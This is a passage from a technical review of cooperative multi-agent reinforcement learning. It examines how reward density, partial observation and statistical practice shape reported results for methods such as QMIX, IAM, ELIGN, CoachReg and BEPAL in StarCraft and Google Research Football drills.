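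Repeating an experiment with different random seeds shows only how much the results vary by chance. A badly tuned version of QMIX can lose every battle with each of five random seeds, and a new method can then beat it with a very small p-value. More seeds would only make it more certain that the new method beats this badly tuned version.

One way to combine evidence from several maps is to calculate the probability of improvement, the chance that one method beats another on a randomly chosen map. Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) did this for their own method against MAPPO in SMAX, in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*. The probability was 0.94 (95% interval 0.85 to 0.99) using each run's highest win rate, and 0.86 (0.73 to 0.95) using the final win rate. They estimated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the calculation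 on many new samples drawn from the existing results. Because the estimate depends on which win rate is used, researchers should choose the measure before they see the results.

### How the damage reward helps

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* encourages using the default reward for damage, kills and victory so that results are comparable. This reward is dense (agents receive it often), and agents already learn from it some of what an agreement reward is meant to teach.

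Suppose two agents each deal 6 damage per shot and face two enemies with 12 health each. If both agents attack the same enemy, they kill it. If they attack different enemies, they deal the same total damage but kill neither. The damage reward is equal in both cases, so only the kill bonus rewards sharing a target. The agents receive this bonus immediately and can learn from it long before they win a battle. If each enemy has 24 health, the first shots earn the same reward either way, and the agents have to connect their choice of target with a later kill.

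Hu and colleagues argue that the SMAC reward also explains why VDN and QMIX do so well there. The reward can be split among the agents by crediting each with the damage it deals, dividing the reward for a kill among those nearby, and crediting everyone with the victory. The team's reward is then roughly a sum of individual rewards. This suits VDN, which sums individual Q-values, and QMIX can represent such a sum too.

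VDN's sum of per-agent values is a poor approximation when agents waste shots. If an enemy has 6 health left, one shot earns 6 points for damage, and so do two simultaneous shots. Ignoring the kill bonus and later rewards, the closest sum assigns 1.5 to firing no shots, 4.5 to firing one and 7.5 to firing two. VDN would therefore value the second shot at 3, although it adds nothing. QMIX can represent the true values because an extra shot never lowers them. Tuned VDN's high scores suggest that errors like this have little effect on performance on the standard maps.

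Zhang and colleagues introduce IAM partly as a remedy for sparse team rewards, which give agents little guidance. In their StarCraft experiments, however, the team receives a reward whenever it damages an enemy. The experiments therefore show that IAM can help when the team reward already guides the agents, but they don't test whether it helps when that reward is sparse.

### StarCraft with a reward only for winning

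Nimonkar and colleagues show how much harder StarCraft becomes without the damage reward. In their SMAX experiments, the team received 1 for winning and nothing otherwise. They trained IPPO, MAPPO and their own method, independent contrastive reinforcement learning (ICRL), for 50 million steps. The highest average win rates were:

| Map | IPPO | MAPPO | ICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 0% | 36% | 94% |
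| 8m | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| 2s3z | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| 3s_v_5z | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| 6h_v_8z | 0% | 0% | 100% |

2s3z is an easy map in SMAC with the usual reward, which includes damage, and even QMIX with its original settings wins every battle. MAPPO never won in SMAX when it was rewarded only for winning. Adding noise to its actions or network weights, or a bonus for more varied actions, did not help. The two simulators also differ, none of the agents had memory, and the standard settings for IPPO and MAPPO may not suit such a rare reward. Still, the contrast is large enough to show that a method's success in SMAC is weak evidence of how it would do without the damage reward.

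ICRL learns from battles that it loses. The researchers specify a goal, here reducing the enemies' total health to zero. A network learns which future situations tend to follow each action by comparing situations that the team later reached with randomly chosen ones. Each agent then prefers actions that the network associates with the goal. A battle that ends with the enemy at half health still shows which actions led there, so the method in effect gets frequent feedback about damage without a reward for it.

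On 2s3z, ICRL's agents learned to concentrate their fire after about 4 million steps, and by the end of training they all attacked the same target. They had no teammate model and no agreement reward. A team can therefore learn to share a target from a good task signal alone, and doing so does not necessarily mean that its members have learned to predict one another.

On SMACv2-style maps, MAPPO learned even with the sparse reward. Its final average win rate was higher than ICRL's with five agents but lower with ten. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that random starts lead agents to explore more widely. Random starts may also produce some easy battles, which give the team its first wins to learn from.

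IAM would probably work poorly before the first win because it derives tendencies from Q-values. If no battle yields a team reward, the Q-values reflect little more than the networks' random starting weights and the intrinsic reward itself, so agreement between them doesn't indicate which enemy to attack. IAM could become useful once the team wins occasionally and its agents begin to prefer some actions for good reasons. Running QMIX and QMIX-IAM on the same SMAC maps with each kind of reward would show when that happens.

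## Results in football

Football drills with the goals-only reward give agents far less to learn from than StarCraft battles do. If a team scores once in 50 attempts, a batch of 32 attempts has a 52% chance of containing no goal. If it scores once in 250 attempts, the chance is 88%.

Because goals are so rare, one training run may master a drill while another never learns to score. *R2D-RL* (2026), which introduces a newer environment based on RoboCup 2D football, includes a drill with a single attacker and an empty goal. Without a mask blocking some actions, QMIX scored in about 67% of attempts, with a spread of 47 percentage points across three runs. Two runs that always score and one that never does would produce these figures. With the mask, the average was 95% and the runs hardly differed. The attacker had no teammates, so large gaps between football results can arise without any difference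 in teamwork.

### IAM's two drills

Zhang and colleagues tested IAM on two drills in which two attackers start outside the penalty area and face a defender and a goalkeeper. In "pass and shoot with keeper", the defender stands next to the attacker on the ball's side of the pitch, and the central attacker is unmarked. In "run, pass and shoot with keeper", the defender stands next to the central attacker instead.

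IAM improved both QMIX and VDN on both drills. The results are learning curves from five runs per method, without a table of final scores.

According to the appendix, the observation is "global to every agent", so each player sees the whole pitch. The result is therefore evidence about sparse rewards, not about partial views. The StarCraft experiments did not test IAM with sparse rewards, because its teams always received the damage reward.

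It is less clear why IAM helped. When one attacker should pass and the other should run into space, their preferences ought to differ, and IAM penalises such differences. Part of the gain may come from the pressure to end episodes early, since a quick shot may work well in these drills whatever the teammate expects. The football experiments compare IAM only with plain QMIX and VDN, so they do not show whether a reward for novelty would have worked as well.

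Medians can exaggerate a difference when runs either succeed or fail completely. With five runs, the median jumps from failure to success when the third run learns the drill. If IAM made no difference and every run had an even chance of learning, IAM's median would be a success and the plain learner's a failure a quarter of the time. But for luck alone to explain the results, this would have to happen with both learners on both drills, which has a probability of only 1 in 256 if the comparisons are independent.

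### ELIGN with limited sight

Ma and colleagues restricted what players could see in the drill "3 versus 1 with keeper", in which three attackers at the edge of the penalty area face one defender and a goalkeeper. The pitch is 2 units long and 0.84 wide, and each player could see the ball and other players only within 0.5 units. The agents trained separately for 5 million steps, with five runs per method.

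| Reward added to the team reward | Mean reward per attempt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Curiosity about own view | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| Curiosity, team version | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| ELIGN, own version | 0.003 | 0.018 |
| ELIGN, team version | 0.022 | 0.001 |
| ELIGN, opponents version | 0.025 | 0.001 |

If a goal is worth 1 and the team never concedes, a mean reward of 0.020 is two goals per 100 attempts. Rewarding agreement with teammates raised the mean reward by 0.002, or one goal per 500 attempts. The standard error of that difference is about 0.0014, so it could easily be due to chance.

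The opponents version, which aims to make players unpredictable to the other side, added one goal in 200 attempts. Its lead over the team reward alone is about 3.5 times the standard error, but this ratio is very rough because the errors are rounded to a single digit. Its lead over the better curiosity reward is only 0.001, with a standard error of about 0.004, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer it to curiosity. Even the best team failed in more than 97% of attempts.

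The figure of 0.003 ± 0.018 for ELIGN's own version looks like a mistake. The standard error cannot be larger than the mean unless at least one run has a negative average, which would require a team to concede more goals than it scored. This is hard to do in a drill that normally ends when the attackers lose the ball. The two numbers may be swapped, since 0.018 ± 0.003 would be in line with the other rows.

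The paper's list of actions may explain why everyone scored so rarely. Ma and colleagues write that players have ten actions, but name only nine: seven directions of movement, sprinting and dribbling. The tenth is probably moving left, the only direction not listed. In that case nobody could pass or shoot, and an attacker would have to run the ball into the goal. Predicting a teammate's next move would then be of limited use, because players could not pass to each other.

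### TeamReg, CoachReg and AIM

In *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy and colleagues used the same drill with 21 actions, including short and high passes. Each player's observation contained the positions and directions of the players and the ball. The researchers tried 25 random configurations of each algorithm, then retrained the best one with ten seeds for 80,000 attempts. Over the last 10,000 attempts, the average returns were:

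| Method | Average return | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| MADDPG with shared networks | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| TeamReg | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| CoachReg | 0.088 | 0.017 |

TeamReg, which trains the players to be predictable, did not measurably improve scoring. Its lead over plain MADDPG is smaller than the standard error of the difference (about 0.0036). CoachReg, which trains the players to recognise the same situation and switch plans together, scored about nine goals in 100 attempts. Its lead over MADDPG is about five times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

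The coach may not account for all of CoachReg's improvement in football, because the experiment did not test a version with the sub-policies but no coach. In the landmark-covering task, such a version averaged a return of 221, compared with 210 for full CoachReg.

Wu and colleagues also tested AIM in football, but they report the scores only in an appendix. They chose this environment because scoring takes frequent cooperation, and they note that it is fully observable. AIM's selection of teammates by accuracy is of little use when nothing is hidden.

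### Predicting hidden facts as a side task

The largest gains in football with limited sight come from a method that leaves the reward alone. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced BEPAL, which trains each agent to predict facts it cannot directly see while it learns to play. It works as follows:

1. The agent encodes what it sees and combines this with messages from its teammates, giving more weight to the more relevant ones.
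2. A recurrent network merges the result with the agent's memory into a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation.
3. From the hidden state, the agent chooses its action and decides whether to broadcast that hidden state to the others.
4. During training, a second network called the belief decoder uses the same hidden state to predict every agent's motion and future reward. The simulator supplies the correct answers.

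The training loss adds the prediction errors to the usual reinforcement learning loss:

$$L = L_{RL} + \lambda \sum_{t}\sum_{i}\Bigl(\mu\,\mathrm{MSE}(b_t, b_{t,i}) + \nu\,\mathrm{MSE}(p_t, p_{t,i})\Bigr)$$

Here $b_t$ is the true motion of the agents at step $t$, $p_t$ is their true future reward, and $b_{t,i}$ and $p_{t,i}$ are agent $i$'s predictions. MSE is the mean squared error, and $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\nu$ are weights. Accurate prediction requires the hidden state to retain information about teammates that rare goals would not train the agent to keep. After training, the agents play without the decoder. Unlike LIAM's encoder, BEPAL's recurrent network also learns from the task reward.

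The football test used 3 versus 1 with keeper and, as in Ma and colleagues' experiment, a sight radius of 0.5. The success rates over five seeds were:

| Side tasks during training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Motion and reward | 83.6% |
| Motion only | 73.0% |
| Reward only | 19.1% |
| None | 8.4% |

Predicting motion accounted for most of the improvement. All the attackers share the reward for a goal, so predicting a teammate's future reward largely duplicates the agent's own value function.

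BEPAL's football gain of 75 percentage points is relative to a version of itself without side tasks. The abstract gives a much smaller figure, an average improvement of 16% over existing methods in football and a chase game called predator-prey. That figure seems to leave football out, because on three predator-prey maps with obstacles, BEPAL needed 15.4%, 10.8% and 21.7% fewer steps than the best rival, an average of 16.0%.

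Huang, Khan and colleagues published a revised version under the same title in 2026. It compares BEPAL with two methods that learn only from the task reward, TarMAC and MAGIC. (This MAGIC is a method for passing messages and has nothing to do with the influence reward of the same name.)

| Communication | Without side task | With BEPAL |
|---|---|---|
| Every player to every other | 30.8% (TarMAC) | 86.3% |
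| Through a network of links | 20.5% (MAGIC) | 63.2% |

These gains are large, but they do not come only from modelling teammates. In the revised version, the decoder also predicts the positions of the ball and the opponents, and who has possession. Comparing it with a version trained to predict only the ball would show how much of the improvement depends on modelling teammates.

The players can also tell each other what they see. BEPAL gained 55 points when every player could message every other and 43 points when the network was more restricted. Huang and colleagues suggest that better communication gives the side task better information. They did not test players without messages, so the result does not show that a player can infer the hidden facts from its own view alone.

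Success rates were higher when prediction error was lower (rank correlation −0.94). However, the measurements appear to come from successive stages of training, so both may have improved only because training continued.

### Newer drills and full matches

Researchers still use the goals-only drills. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the run, pass and shoot with keeper drill, so IAM could be retested on it alongside a current method. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a drill with four attackers against two defenders and a keeper. Both papers describe each player's observation as local information about that player, nearby teammates, opponents and the ball. Zhang and colleagues describe observations in the same simulator as global, so anyone comparing scores has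 to check what each study's observations contain.

Win rates are also less precise when they come from fewer test attempts. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates win rates from 16 attempts for each of five seeds, or 80 in total. If the true win rate were 50%, the measured rate would have a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, even if the five trained teams were equally good.

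In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), an influence reward also showed promise when three attackers started near midfield against three defenders and a keeper. Plain MAPPO scored in one of ten test episodes, and MAPPO with the influence reward scored in seven. Passes rose from 6.3% to 9.0% of actions in possession, and the time the team held the ball without passing fell by 43%. The increase in passing is a more direct sign of teamwork than the higher score, but the paper describes the experiment as preliminary.

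Some recent work in football models opponents. *SLICR* (2026) uses LIAM as a baseline in a drill where one attacker faces five defenders and a keeper. The test teams defend in different styles, such as pressing or staying deep. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar drill but moves two of the five defenders in front of the attacker. The attacker has no attacking teammate to model in either drill.

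Full matches are a much larger problem. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes TiZero as the first method reported to master the 11-against-11 game from scratch, after 45 days of training with extensive computing power. TiZero relied on self-play and a curriculum of gradually harder tasks. The published football scores for IAM, ELIGN, TeamReg, CoachReg and BEPAL come from drills with two or three attackers, so they give little indication of how these methods would perform with a whole team.

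### A fair test with partial views

The football results strengthen the case that IAM can help when rewards are rare. They do not yet show that an agreement reward helps players who see only part of the pitch, because the only direct test is ELIGN's experiment, in which players hardly ever scored. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) notes that players normally observe nearly everything and suggests limiting their vision in future work.

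An observation radius of 0.5 may not limit what the attackers see much at the start of a drill, since half the pitch's width is only 0.42. If they stand 0.3 to 0.4 from the goal line and within 0.2 of the pitch's lengthwise centre line, each can see both teammates and the keeper. Huang and colleagues report that the ball and teammates often move out of range later. Researchers should measure how often they do, and choose a smaller radius if it is rare.

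The best design would train four teams on the same drill, with and without the teammate model, and with full and limited sight. If $S$ is the success rate, the quantity of interest is

$$\bigl(S^{limited}_{model} - S^{limited}_{plain}\bigr) - \bigl(S^{full}_{model} - S^{full}_{plain}\bigr)$$

If the model raises success from 30% to 60% with limited sight and from 70% to 80% with full sight, its gain is 20 points larger with limited sight. The 10-point gain with full sight must have come from something other than filling in hidden information, such as better predictions of teammates' actions or time pressure. For this comparison, the team without the model should not already be close to 100% with full sight, so that it has room to improve.

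All four teams need memory, the full set of passes and shots, and the same communication rules. Banning messages would give the cleanest comparison. Running the experiment with both the goals-only reward and the denser one would separate the difficulty caused by partial observation from that caused by infrequent goals.

The drill also has to give players a reason to observe their teammates. Players who always train together may learn a set move instead of watching each other, although *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) notes that the simulator contains some randomness, which makes exact repetition less reliable. *CooT* (2025) addresses this in 3 versus 1 with keeper by training two of the attackers with 144 different reward functions, which gives them a wide range of habits. The third attacker has to adapt to whichever pair it meets. If its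 view is also limited, it has to infer what kind of partners it has from what it can see.

Training each version at least ten times and plotting every run would show whether a method leads to better play or only learns the drill in more runs. Testing each trained team on 1,000 attempts would keep the standard error of its success rate below 1.6 percentage points.
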